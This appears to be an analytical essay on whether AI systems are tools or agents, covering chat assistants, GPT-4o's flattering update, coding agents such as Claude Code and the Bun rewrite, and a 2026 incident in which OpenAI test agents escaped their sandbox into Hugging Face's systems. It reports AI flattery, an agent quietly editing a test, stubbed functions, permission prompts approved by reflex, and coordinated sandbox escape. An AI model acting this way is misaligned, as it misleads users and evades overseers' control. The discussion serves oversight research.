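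Preset limits can replace a person's attention here because most trading problems show up in a few numbers, such as the price, the number of shares and the total amount at risk. A simple program can check those numbers before each order goes out. Nobody could write a similar limit for Google's information agent when it looks for an apartment with "good light", because no number would show that it had wrongly rejected one.

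## General-purpose chat assistants

People can ask a text-only chat assistant for help with almost anything they can put into words, but it does nothing until they ask. A trading program, by contrast, does one kind of job and runs without waiting for requests. The text-only assistant is therefore a good test of how much flexibility alone matters. Many chat products can now also operate other programs, which gives them more autonomy.

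### How one model does many tasks

A language model starts out as a program that predicts text. Developers split a vast amount of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Its error depends on p, the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

error = −ln p

The error is 0.51 if p was 0.6 and 3.00 if p was 0.05. The training software adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the average error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished model writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting the next.

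At this stage, the model learns something about how to do tasks without being given a list of them. People's writing includes reports followed by summaries and questions followed by answers, and the model can't predict the second part well without picking up something about how to produce it. But the model is still awkward to direct. If someone types "Please shorten this letter", it may continue with another request, because the text could plausibly come from a page of writing exercises.

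Developers therefore train the model further on requests paired with good replies. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's description of this step as "supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses written by humans". Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes replies, people or other software score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The training examples cover a tiny fraction of what users will ask for, but the model learns to follow instructions in other requests too.

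When someone uses a chat assistant, the model receives two sets of written instructions. The developer's come first, in a hidden text called a system prompt, which might set the tone or rule out certain topics. The user's message follows. The model processes both as one text and continues it with a reply. A company can turn the same model into a maths tutor or a customer service agent by rewriting the system prompt.

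### Shortening a letter

Suppose a tenant wants to cut a letter to her landlord about a broken boiler from 600 words to 200. In a word processor, she can delete sentences, search for phrases she has repeated, check the word count, and undo a cut. Each command works the same way every time, and she decides what to remove.

A chat assistant's user can paste in a letter and type "Cut this to 200 words, keep it polite, and don't lose the dates." *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with conventional software, where the user chooses an operation. With an AI system, the user describes an outcome, and the system determines which operations will produce it. The paper credits the usability expert Jakob Nielsen with calling this "intent-based outcome specification".

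The tenant doesn't have to know what a command is called or whether it exists, and she can ask for things no designer would have made a button for, such as a version the landlord's elderly mother could follow. If the ending is too soft, she can say so and get another draft.

But the request may be ambiguous or incomplete, which Terry and colleagues call the specification problem. "Keep it polite" could turn a demand for repairs by Friday into a hope that someone will look at the boiler soon. They suggest that the system state its interpretation before starting. For example, if asked to "Write a TODO app", it could reply that it will write a basic one in JavaScript and HTML that lets people add and delete items. They also describe a research system that lets the user edit a plain outline of the program before it writes the code. The tenant could similarly ask the assistant to list the points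 it plans to keep. This gives her back some control, although the assistant generates the list too, and the letter may not follow it.

A chat assistant has no list of functions. A command prints Tesseract's hidden options, but even the developer of a chat assistant couldn't list everything the assistant can do. No one can write a proper manual for it either, because developers can publish advice on wording requests but can't state in advance what a particular sentence will produce.

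Testers also lack an exact specification for a chat assistant's replies. To test a word processor's Cut command, they select some text, use the command, and check that the text has disappeared and is ready to paste. Any other result is a fault. But a request for a shorter, politer letter has thousands of acceptable answers and no exact rule for recognising them. Developers can grade the replies to a large sample of requests, but a good average doesn't guarantee a good reply to a request outside the sample.

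So a chat assistant fails the tool paradigm's tests of fixed functions and a complete interface. It fits the paradigm much better on autonomy. The assistant chooses the words, including which of the tenant's complaints to drop, but the letter has no effect on the landlord until the tenant sends it.

### What people ask for

OpenAI learns what people use ChatGPT for by studying their messages afterwards. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) estimated that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. The study used software to classify conversations by topic and found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of them.

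OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a study of 1.5 million conversations. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, for a piece of work such as a draft or a program in 40%, and for neither in 11%. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, two-thirds of writing requests were to edit or translate text that users already had.

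Each of the three topics is very broad. Practical guidance, for example, covers both algebra lessons and exercise plans, which no conventional program would have offered together. Even the rare uses account for many messages. Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, and United Nations University concludes that most people treat ChatGPT as a tool and not as a friend. But at 2.5 billion messages a day, 1.9% is more than 47 million.

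Newer figures suggest that people find more uses for ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people had tried twice as many kinds of task six months after signing up as they had in their first 28 days. The count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and it includes tasks that people tried once and gave up on. OpenAI identified the tasks by using a classifier to sort messages into 53 categories. A word processor's makers wouldn't need a classifier to list its commands, because they defined those commands themselves.

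By August 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). People were more than twice as likely to ask it for a finished piece of work when using it for their jobs as outside work. These figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product. According to its *Signals individual data* (2026), they also exclude accounts run by organisations and its coding product, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical uses.

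### The update that flattered people

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI had intended it to make the model more intuitive and helpful. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company acknowledged that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and that this could be a safety problem, for instance for someone's mental health.

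The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* reports the company's explanation that training had given too much weight to users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings. A made-up example shows how a change in weight can make a model favor flattery. Suppose someone asks about a risky business plan. The main training signal gives a candid reply 7 points and a flattering one 6, while the thumbs-up signal gives them 3 and 5. If the total score is the main signal plus a weight w times the thumbs-up signal, the flattering reply scores higher when w is above 0.5.

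| Weight w | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 7.0 | Candid |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | Neither |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | Flattering |

Developers can make an assistant flatter users without anyone asking for flattery, because raising one number changes which reply is preferred, on this topic and probably on many others. Such a fault can affect any conversation, whereas a fault in a word processor's Cut command affects only cutting.

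A chat assistant has nothing like the fixed display procedure that Karnofsky proposed, because its output is the wording itself. In GPT-4o's case, training had favoured wording that pleased people. A text-only system can evidently influence its users in ways nobody chose, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4o was aiming at approval.

OpenAI promised changes to its training methods and system prompts in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It added that one default personality couldn't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery was a problem for the whole industry and doubted that small fixes would be enough. OpenAI could at least withdraw the update easily, because it still had the earlier version.

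### Visible controls or a helpful agent

Long before chat assistants existed, software designers argued about what users lose when they hand work over to software. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from those debates.

Shneiderman defended "direct manipulation", a term he had coined in 1982. The user points at things on the screen, every action is quick and reversible, and the result appears within about a tenth of a second. His FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity, and the user could drag a slider to remove the long ones. Another display plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and how long they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Shneiderman's team saw odd lines of dots and suspected a bug. They clicked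 on the dots and found drug cases from one county, all brought in on the same day. He doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to anticipate such a pattern.

He preferred visible controls for three main reasons. First, they are predictable. He pointed out that operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off automatic systems when they are unsure what the systems will do, even if the systems could have helped. Second, visible controls keep the user in control. Third, people who are in control can take responsibility for the result, whereas talk of intelligent agents hides the fact that programmers or operators cause computer failures.

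Maes wanted software that learns a person's interests, takes the initiative and keeps running while the person does something else. Her group's Kasbah system sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9, and wait most of two months before cutting the price. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to display on a screen, that most new users had no training, and that overloaded people have to delegate, just as she wouldn't fix her own car's engine even if she had a perfect interface for doing it.

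Shneiderman and Maes ended up closer to agreement. He conceded "half a point", accepting software that adapts out of sight, as a car's engine does, as long as the part people use stays predictable. She agreed that agents need good conventional interfaces alongside them, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. She also preferred to use agents for tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as suggesting a web page.

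Neither Shneiderman nor Maes foresaw the chat assistant. Shneiderman said that natural language interaction "has not been a success", and named several discontinued products for searching databases and working with spreadsheets. He was right about those products, but their failure didn't predict what came later. Maes pointed out that most agents didn't use natural language.

His objections to software that takes the initiative mostly don't apply to a text-only assistant, because it waits for a message. The assistant also keeps some of the advantages of direct manipulation. The tenant can revise her letter in small steps, and the original stays unchanged until she replaces it.

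Predictability is a much bigger problem. Because developers build in some randomness, the same request can produce different letters, and in April 2025 people who hadn't changed how they used ChatGPT found that it treated them differently than before. The blank text box also doesn't show users everything available, which is what Shneiderman valued most in his displays. A person who doesn't think to ask the assistant to check the letter for legal mistakes may never learn that it could have done so.

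Shneiderman also thought that software that presents itself as a person misleads people and weakens their sense of responsibility. Chat assistants write as "I" and apologise for errors, so this objection applies to them more than to most of the agents Maes was building. However, a tenant who signs a letter drafted by an assistant is still responsible for it.

Shneiderman added a story to the printed debate that is a better guide to harder cases. Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Someone used it to photograph the debate without knowing that it focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, and most of the pictures were blurred. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, the photographer for using it wrongly, and perhaps the manufacturer for giving no warning. Responsibility for a chat assistant's bad advice can be divided in a similar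 way, except that nobody can explain beforehand exactly where the assistant will go wrong.

Maes's case depends on errors doing little harm, which is true when someone wants a party invitation written. But people type questions about medicines into the same text box, and the interface doesn't change when a mistake could do more harm.

### Tool, agent or simulator

*Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (Petillo and Herring, 2025), part of a series of posts on LessWrong, presents three ways to understand the model behind a chat assistant. It defines each by the shortest useful description of what a system does. An agent is best described by the outcome it brings about, a tool by what it lets someone else do, and a simulator by the patterns it reproduces.

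They use chess to illustrate the difference between an agent and a simulator. One program, like DeepMind's AlphaZero, learns to win by trial and error and tries to win from every position. Another learns to imitate grandmasters and makes a mistake wherever a grandmaster probably would. Both appear to be trying to win, but only the first is an agent in their sense.

"Tool," by contrast, describes a relationship. A donkey is a tool to a farmer but also has drives of its own. A chat assistant could therefore be a tool to the tenant and also something else.

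According to simulator theory, a model trained only to predict text has no aims and reproduces the patterns of human writing. Because that writing depicts people with aims, the model can produce a character who argues, persuades or schemes. The helpful assistant is one such character. Instruction training and reinforcement learning then make some kinds of output more likely across all conversations, which makes the whole system more like an agent.

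A commenter objected that the two readings aren't alternatives, because people are agents and a model of human writing therefore simulates agents. The reply accepted the overlap but argued that reinforcement learning produces something more like AlphaZero, an agent that uses a simulator's output. After reading more of the series, the commenter decided that the disagreement was mostly about terminology. That may be right, but the two readings imply different dangers, which the next post, *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, describes.

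| Reading | Predicted risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Depends on the user | People can misuse it or make mistakes with it |
| Agent | High | It pursues a measurable stand-in for what people want, at the expense of everything else |
| Simulator | Mild to moderate | It may produce a harmful character, or a decent one that gives way under pressure |

The post illustrates the last two with an AI system that trades shares and could profit from inside information. If the system is mainly an agent, its developers might penalise it for breaking the law. But they can penalise only what they detect, so training also rewards not getting caught. If it is mainly a simulator, it behaves as the character it is playing would. If that character is a decent trader, it would usually refuse, but might give in if the company applied enough pressure.

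A critic replied that people have goals of their own and often fall short of their own values, so a faithful simulation of a person isn't automatically safe. The response agreed and said the post had used "alignment" too loosely, meaning only that simulators are less likely to pursue some alien goal without limit. This makes the simulator's moderate rating less reassuring, since a chat assistant can do a lot of harm in entirely human ways.

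The tool, agent and simulator readings each help explain the GPT-4o update. If GPT-4o was a tool, OpenAI had replaced it with a worse one, and users had to notice for themselves when it praised their plans too highly. If it was an agent, it had learned to seek approval as a proxy for being helpful. If it was a simulator, training had made it produce one character, an eager flatterer, too often.

An experiment could help separate the simulator and agent readings. Researchers could tell the flattering version to play a blunt editor. If it then criticised people freely, that would favour the simulator reading. If it still found ways to please them, that would favour the agent reading. A mixed result seems quite likely because, as Petillo and Herring write in their overview of the series, real systems blend all three.

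For a text-only assistant, the simulator reading seems to best explain flexibility, such as how a program without a function for shortening letters can shorten one. The agent reading better explains why training on ratings pushes so many different conversations in the same direction. The tool reading explains neither, but it accurately describes the tenant's own position, since she asked for a draft and can throw it away.

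### Margaryan's reply to Harari

In a television interview quoted in Margaryan's *AI is not an agent* (2025), the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent" because it is the first technology that can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. He added that it could take power away from people.

Anoush Margaryan, who studies digital work at Copenhagen Business School, considers this a serious mistake. In her view, an agent acts with forethought and intention, and monitors and reflects on its own conduct, which she thinks machines can't currently do. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because collaboration requires partners of similar status who can bear moral responsibility. She sees AI as an advanced tool that serves people's purposes and should stay under their control.

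Part of the dispute is about the word "agent", which Harari applies according to what a system can do and Margaryan according to what kind of being it is.

Harari's claim is weakest where he says "by itself". An assistant can suggest an argument the tenant hadn't thought of, and it decides which of her sentences to cut, but she asked it to, and it can't send the letter. His "first technology" is also doubtful. The program that sold E-mini contracts in 2010 used a one-sentence rule to decide how many to sell each minute. If that counts as a decision, AI wasn't the first technology to make one, and if it doesn't, Harari needs to explain what more a decision requires.

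Margaryan relies heavily on her definition. She states that machines lack forethought and intention, but doesn't say how anyone could tell if a future system had them. She also moves from the claim that AI is a tool to the claim that it should remain one. The second claim is a demand about how people build and use these systems, and it would be unnecessary if every system they might build were a tool.

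Her better argument is about power. Citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, she writes that when people seem to lose agency to machines, it really passes to those who design and control the machines. The GPT-4o update fits this well. A few people at OpenAI changed how training weighed one kind of feedback, and an assistant with hundreds of millions of users began to encourage its users' impulses. Calling the model an agent would draw attention away from the people who made that choice, but calling it a tool is also misleading because it suggests that users decide what it does, and they hadn't chosen this behavior.

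Margaryan's description of how people use the text-only assistant is more accurate than Harari's, though the assistant is a tool only in the everyday sense, not by Tallinn and Ngo's definition. Harari's description would become more accurate if the tenant gave the assistant access to her email and told it to get the boiler fixed.

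## Coding agents and supervised delegation

A coding agent takes requests in ordinary language, like a chat assistant, and carries out its own decisions, like a trading program. The programmer describes a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes or gets stuck. It therefore departs from the tool paradigm in both flexibility and autonomy, although it normally starts only when someone gives it a task.

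### From suggestions to tasks

GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in 2021, suggested code inside the programmer's editor. It predicted the next line or few lines and displayed them in grey. Programmers could ignore the suggestion and keep typing. It entered the file only if they pressed a key to accept it, so they still chose each action.

Coding agents run on the same kind of language model, but their developers connect its output to other programs, a step Karnofsky had expected few people to want. The model receives the request and descriptions of the operations it can perform, such as reading or editing a file or running a command. It then writes either a reply or an instruction to perform one of them. Ordinary software carries out the instruction and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes a reply without an instruction.

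Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but a customer who spent exactly $50 had to pay $5 for delivery. A programmer types "Customers who spend exactly $50 still pay for delivery. Fix it." The agent might proceed like this:

| Step | What the agent does | What it decides without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the project for "delivery" and opens three of the eleven files it finds | Which files matter |
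| 2 | Finds a rule that makes delivery free if the total is "> 50" | That this rule is the cause, and that "total" is the right figure to compare |
| 3 | Changes ">" to ">=" | Not to check whether the shop's mobile app has its own copy of the rule |
| 4 | Runs the project's tests, one of which fails because it expects a $50 order to cost $55 | That the test is wrong and the new code is right |
| 5 | Changes the test to expect $50 and runs all the tests again | That passing them is enough evidence to stop |
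| 6 | Reports "Fixed the free-delivery rule. All tests pass." | Not to mention that it changed a test |

The agent was right to change the test here, but the same kind of edit could make a wrong fix look correct. The programmer can find the edit by reading the list of changed lines. The decisions in steps 1 and 3 are harder to discover because they don't appear there.

*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, examined who made such decisions in about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude, the model behind the agent. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Each user message led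 to about ten actions, and occasionally more than a hundred. The classification was based on transcripts, so it may well have missed decisions like the one in step 3, where the agent never looked.

Users who knew the subject of the task well delegated more. Each of their messages set off about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. Among users rated intermediate or higher, 28 to 33% of sessions ended with firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, compared with 15% for novices. The ratings were for knowledge of the problem, so an accountant who had never used the programming language could still rate as an expert on a bookkeeping script. It is somewhat reassuring that the people who delegate most are also the best placed to notice a mistake. But a model produced the ratings, based partly on whether users corrected Claude. Passing tests are also the same kind of evidence that the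 agent in the delivery example had altered.

### How closely people watch

By default, Claude Code originally asked permission before every file change and command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users could turn this off, and many did as they gained experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions.

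The study also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but not every interruption was a form of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), while 17% of interruptions occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

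Permission requests seem to be a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of them. Most of the requests are probably harmless, but Hyrax, a website that covered the new default, reports a test in which people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Hyrax infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex, though users may also reject a plan simply because they want something different.

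Several subscription plans now start in "auto mode", in which Claude makes the permission decisions and automatic safeguards check each action before it runs. The test supports this change, as does Knight Capital's experience. But a classifier must judge what a command will do, which is harder than enforcing a trading limit, and this one missed 116 of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to remove interruptions, since it reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes.

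### Autonomy as a design choice

Anthropic made Claude Code more autonomous by changing a default setting, without changing the model. The main point of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role and illustrates them with an agent asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The agent has the same model, software and computer at every level.

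| Level | User's role | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the research and does it, while the agent suggests searches and summarises pages on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work. The agent reads reports, the user analyses data, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking the user which topics to explore further |
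| 4 | Approver | The agent chooses the data itself and asks only for things like a password or final approval of the format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent produces the whole report. The user can read its logs or switch it off, but can't redirect it |

GitHub Copilot in 2021 was at level 1. Claude Code's level depends on how someone uses it. It stays near the middle of the scale or below when the user discusses the plan and approves each edit, and it moves towards level 4 in auto mode. It doesn't reach level 5 in an ordinary session because the user can interrupt and give new instructions.

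The usage data supports the claim that capability and autonomy are separate. Anthropic found that agents' longest working times rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Developers can choose how much autonomy to give an agent, but its capability affects which choices are attractive. Few people would leave a weak agent alone with important work, and the competitive pressure that Gwern describes puts developers who hold back a strong one at a disadvantage.

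Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent will operate. To find that level, a tester would let the agent attempt tasks alone, then add human involvement until its success rate was high enough. This test doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability. An agent that never asks for help but often fails would need a lot of human involvement to pass, so it would get a low autonomy level, even though its owner could leave it running unattended.

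### Tools that read and tools that act

The tools connected to an agent determine what it can do, and its autonomy determines how much of that it does without a person. *How are AI agents used?* examined these tools by searching GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and Smithery, a registry of tools built for the Model Context Protocol. Removing duplicates and unsuitable entries left 19,388 packages containing 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act, and 14 people with advanced degrees who checked samples agreed with it 81% of the time.

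About 51% of the tools could only read, while 36% could act. But tools for acting accounted for 65% of downloads in February 2026, up from 27% in November 2024. Much of the rise came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. These are harder to restrict than single-purpose tools, because an agent can use the same browser to fetch a needed file or a harmful one.

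A download doesn't show that an agent used a tool, and download figures existed for only about a fifth of the packages. The study also counted each download of a package as a use of every tool in it. The trend is probably real, but the actual share of agents' behaviour that consists of acting could be quite different from the study's estimate.

Most actions also seem easy to undo. In a sample of nearly a million operations by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the operations. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for highly complex ones, which are harder to check. Anthropic used Claude to make these classifications too, and Claude could not see any checks that customers carried out elsewhere.

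### A million lines in eleven days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner used Claude Code and an unreleased Claude model in May 2026 to translate Bun, a program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. A programmer can read every changed line in a small bug fix, but this was impossible for the translation. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which acquired it in December 2025.

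Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig. Zig programmers have to write the code that releases memory the program no longer needs, and Bun had many bugs in which it released memory too early, twice or never. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler catches many of these mistakes before the program runs.

The translation took 11 days and about 50 workflows. In a typical workflow, one copy of Claude wrote or fixed code, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At most four workflows ran at once, with 16 copies of Claude in each.

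Sumner made the main planning decisions. He chose to translate everything at once and to keep the original design, so that the team would recognise the new code. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. After that he mostly watched the output, and when something went wrong he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

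Two minutes into the main run, copies of Claude that shared a folder began shelving and discarding each other's unsaved changes, so he prohibited the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so the code would have compiled without doing the work. Claude also added long comments to justify its workarounds, so he told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

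To read the million or so lines of new code within the 11 days, he would have had to get through more than one line a second, day and night. He relied instead on three main checks:

- **Tests.** Bun's tests didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so he could run the same ones on the new version. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million individual checks. He accepted the new code after the tests had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were being skipped.
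- **Review by Claude.** The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the reasoning behind them, and their instructions were to assume that the code was wrong. In one case, the code gave some memory to another program to release later, and then released it immediately as well. It had compiled without an error, but a reviewer caught it.
- **His own reading.** He compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked whether the reviewers were catching discrepancies.

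Two days after the new code went into Bun's main version, Liu (2026) objected that no human had read all of it. Liu argued that tests check known behaviour, and that passing them doesn't show that a program handles errors properly or works under stress.

Sumner's later account partly supports this objection. The translation introduced 19 known faults in things that had worked before, and his team has since fixed them. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran it, but Rust omitted it from the finished program, along with a necessary instruction inside it. In another case, Claude left in a temporary value that reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the new limit. The tests and the reviewers had not caught these faults.

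The result nevertheless seems good. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, and that Claude Code itself has run on it since June 17 with few users noticing. Willison (2026) found the version number of the unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year, though his employer sells the product. Anthropic says its developers migrated ten other code packages in one month, including some with hundreds of thousands of lines.

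Translation suits this method unusually well because the old program already defined what the new one should do, and thousands of tests could detect a difference. Someone who asks an agent for a new product usually has no existing program to compare it with and no such set of tests.

### What supervised delegation requires

Sumner described a task in words, left most of the execution to software and kept correcting it. This resembles supervised delegation, which Tallinn and Ngo place between the tool paradigm and the full autonomy paradigm.

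One definition of an aligned delegate is a system that tries to do only what its principal intends, within the scope of its assigned tasks. The definition concerns what the system is trying to do, so a delegate can misunderstand a request or fail at it and still be aligned. The definition has four main parts.

People give agents tasks in language, so a task's scope includes what a reasonable listener would understand from the context as well as the literal words. A request to "fix" a delivery charge implies that the agent shouldn't do it by making all deliveries free.

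The system has no goals outside that scope. It doesn't pursue anything when nobody is using it, and it doesn't adopt a wider aim, such as making the shop more profitable, just because one task served that aim.

A supervised delegate defers to its principal. Tallinn and Ngo warn against building systems that take actions their principals have explicitly forbidden. A system designed to serve people's ideal preferences might decide that it understood those preferences better than they did, and then hide information or disobey. The rule restricts only what a delegate does, so it may still refuse illegal or unethical instructions. Its principals can also limit one another. The user gives instructions within the developer's terms, and both must obey the law.

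**Users keep evaluating the system.** Developers can't anticipate every use of a general system, so Tallinn and Ngo want users to report misunderstandings, omissions and unrequested actions. Developers would use these reports in further training, penalising even helpful behaviour if it fell outside the task.

Tallinn and Ngo accept that this makes a delegate less useful in some ways. It wouldn't take a beneficial action that nobody had asked for, or actively stop its user from making a series of bad choices. They see these restrictions as an advantage because the restrictions set a clear boundary before full autonomy, which people might otherwise reach gradually without understanding the risks.

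Training such a system is difficult because it can learn a different goal from the intended one. Tallinn and Ngo imagine training a system to follow instructions in a virtual world full of traps. The system learns to avoid traps because it can't complete its task if it gets trapped. It may avoid them only to complete tasks, or it may come to value survival for its own sake, and its behaviour would look the same either way. Trainers could sometimes instruct it to walk into a trap and reward it for obeying, which would penalise a system that valued survival for its own sake. But real training would contain many such accidental incentives, and nobody could list them all.

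They also doubt that human supervision will be enough in the long run. Experts already struggle to tell a brilliant move from a blunder when a computer plays chess or Go. A system that learns from people's evaluations may also learn to influence the evaluators. In one experiment, a person rewarded a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball, and the hand learned to move between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the ball.

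Tallinn and Ngo suggest having AI help with supervision, though they consider this whole approach speculative. Some of the help would come from tools, such as a model that imitates human evaluations or software that shows how a system reaches its decisions. Another AI delegate could also supervise. In a proposal called Debate, two systems argue for opposite conclusions, each with a reason to expose the other's errors, and a person judges. The judge still has to recognise deceptive arguments.

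### How coding agents compare

Coding agents easily meet the requirement about language, since they accept tasks in ordinary words and generally work out much that the user leaves unsaid. The empty functions in the Bun project were an exception, because Claude followed the words of the request but missed its purpose. By Tallinn and Ngo's definition, Claude could have been an aligned delegate that honestly misunderstood the request, or it could have been trying only to make the errors disappear, and the outcome alone isn't enough to tell which.

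This problem also affects the requirement about goals. A coding agent normally stops when its task is done and stays inactive until the next one, as a delegate should. This behavior doesn't show what the agent is trying to do during the task, and agents have gone far outside their scope, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

Users can interrupt a coding agent, reject its plan or forbid a command, and in the Bun project new instructions were usually enough to change the agent's behaviour. Other controls work whether or not the agent defers to anyone. When Bun's tests threatened to overload the computer, the job "needed stronger isolation than 'please'", so Sumner had the operating system limit the memory and processing power the tests could use.

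The ban on unrequested help is harder to apply. If the agent in the delivery example had found the same mistake in the mobile app, it could reasonably have treated fixing it as part of the request. Correcting a spelling mistake on the same page would strictly have been outside the request, though many programmers would be pleased. An agent could avoid the difficulty by mentioning what else it had found and letting the programmer decide.

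Current practice seems weakest at continuous evaluation. Users respond to coding agents constantly, but a person who approves 97% of requests tells developers little about which actions were right. Tallinn and Ngo warned against inferring too much from behaviour such as clicks and preferred to ask users directly, but direct ratings can mislead too, as ChatGPT's flattering update showed. Detailed corrections like Sumner's are more informative, but he understood the software thoroughly and spent most of 11 days watching it.

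In the Bun project, two copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of work, an early form of AI supervising AI. Separate copies don't share the reasoning of the copy that wrote the code, but they come from the same training and may overlook the same things. The compiler and the tests were a more independent check because they apply fixed rules regardless of which model wrote the code.

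## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each agent its own exercise to solve in a closed environment, and no one had told any of them to access Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI didn't discover that the intruders were its own agents until July 20, whereas in the Bun project, Sumner watched his agents and corrected them as they worked.

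Two detailed accounts came out on August 26: a technical report from OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and the reasoning they wrote while working. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the team left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. METR warns that this model made mistakes and may have described the agents too charitably.

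### The exercises and the sandbox

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. Each exercise gives the agent a program with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a secret piece of data. The instructions stated that any other method would fail.

Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 exercises that no model had ever solved.

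OpenAI meant to keep each agent in a sandbox, cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so they shared an internal store of software packages, which they used to reach the internet and leave messages. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The remaining agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose public version has more safeguards.

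### What the agents were after

On July 8, an agent with an impossible exercise left a note in the shared store asking for ideas, and others replied. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, handed out assignments and vetoed one another's plans. Some risked failing their own exercises to get information for the other agents.

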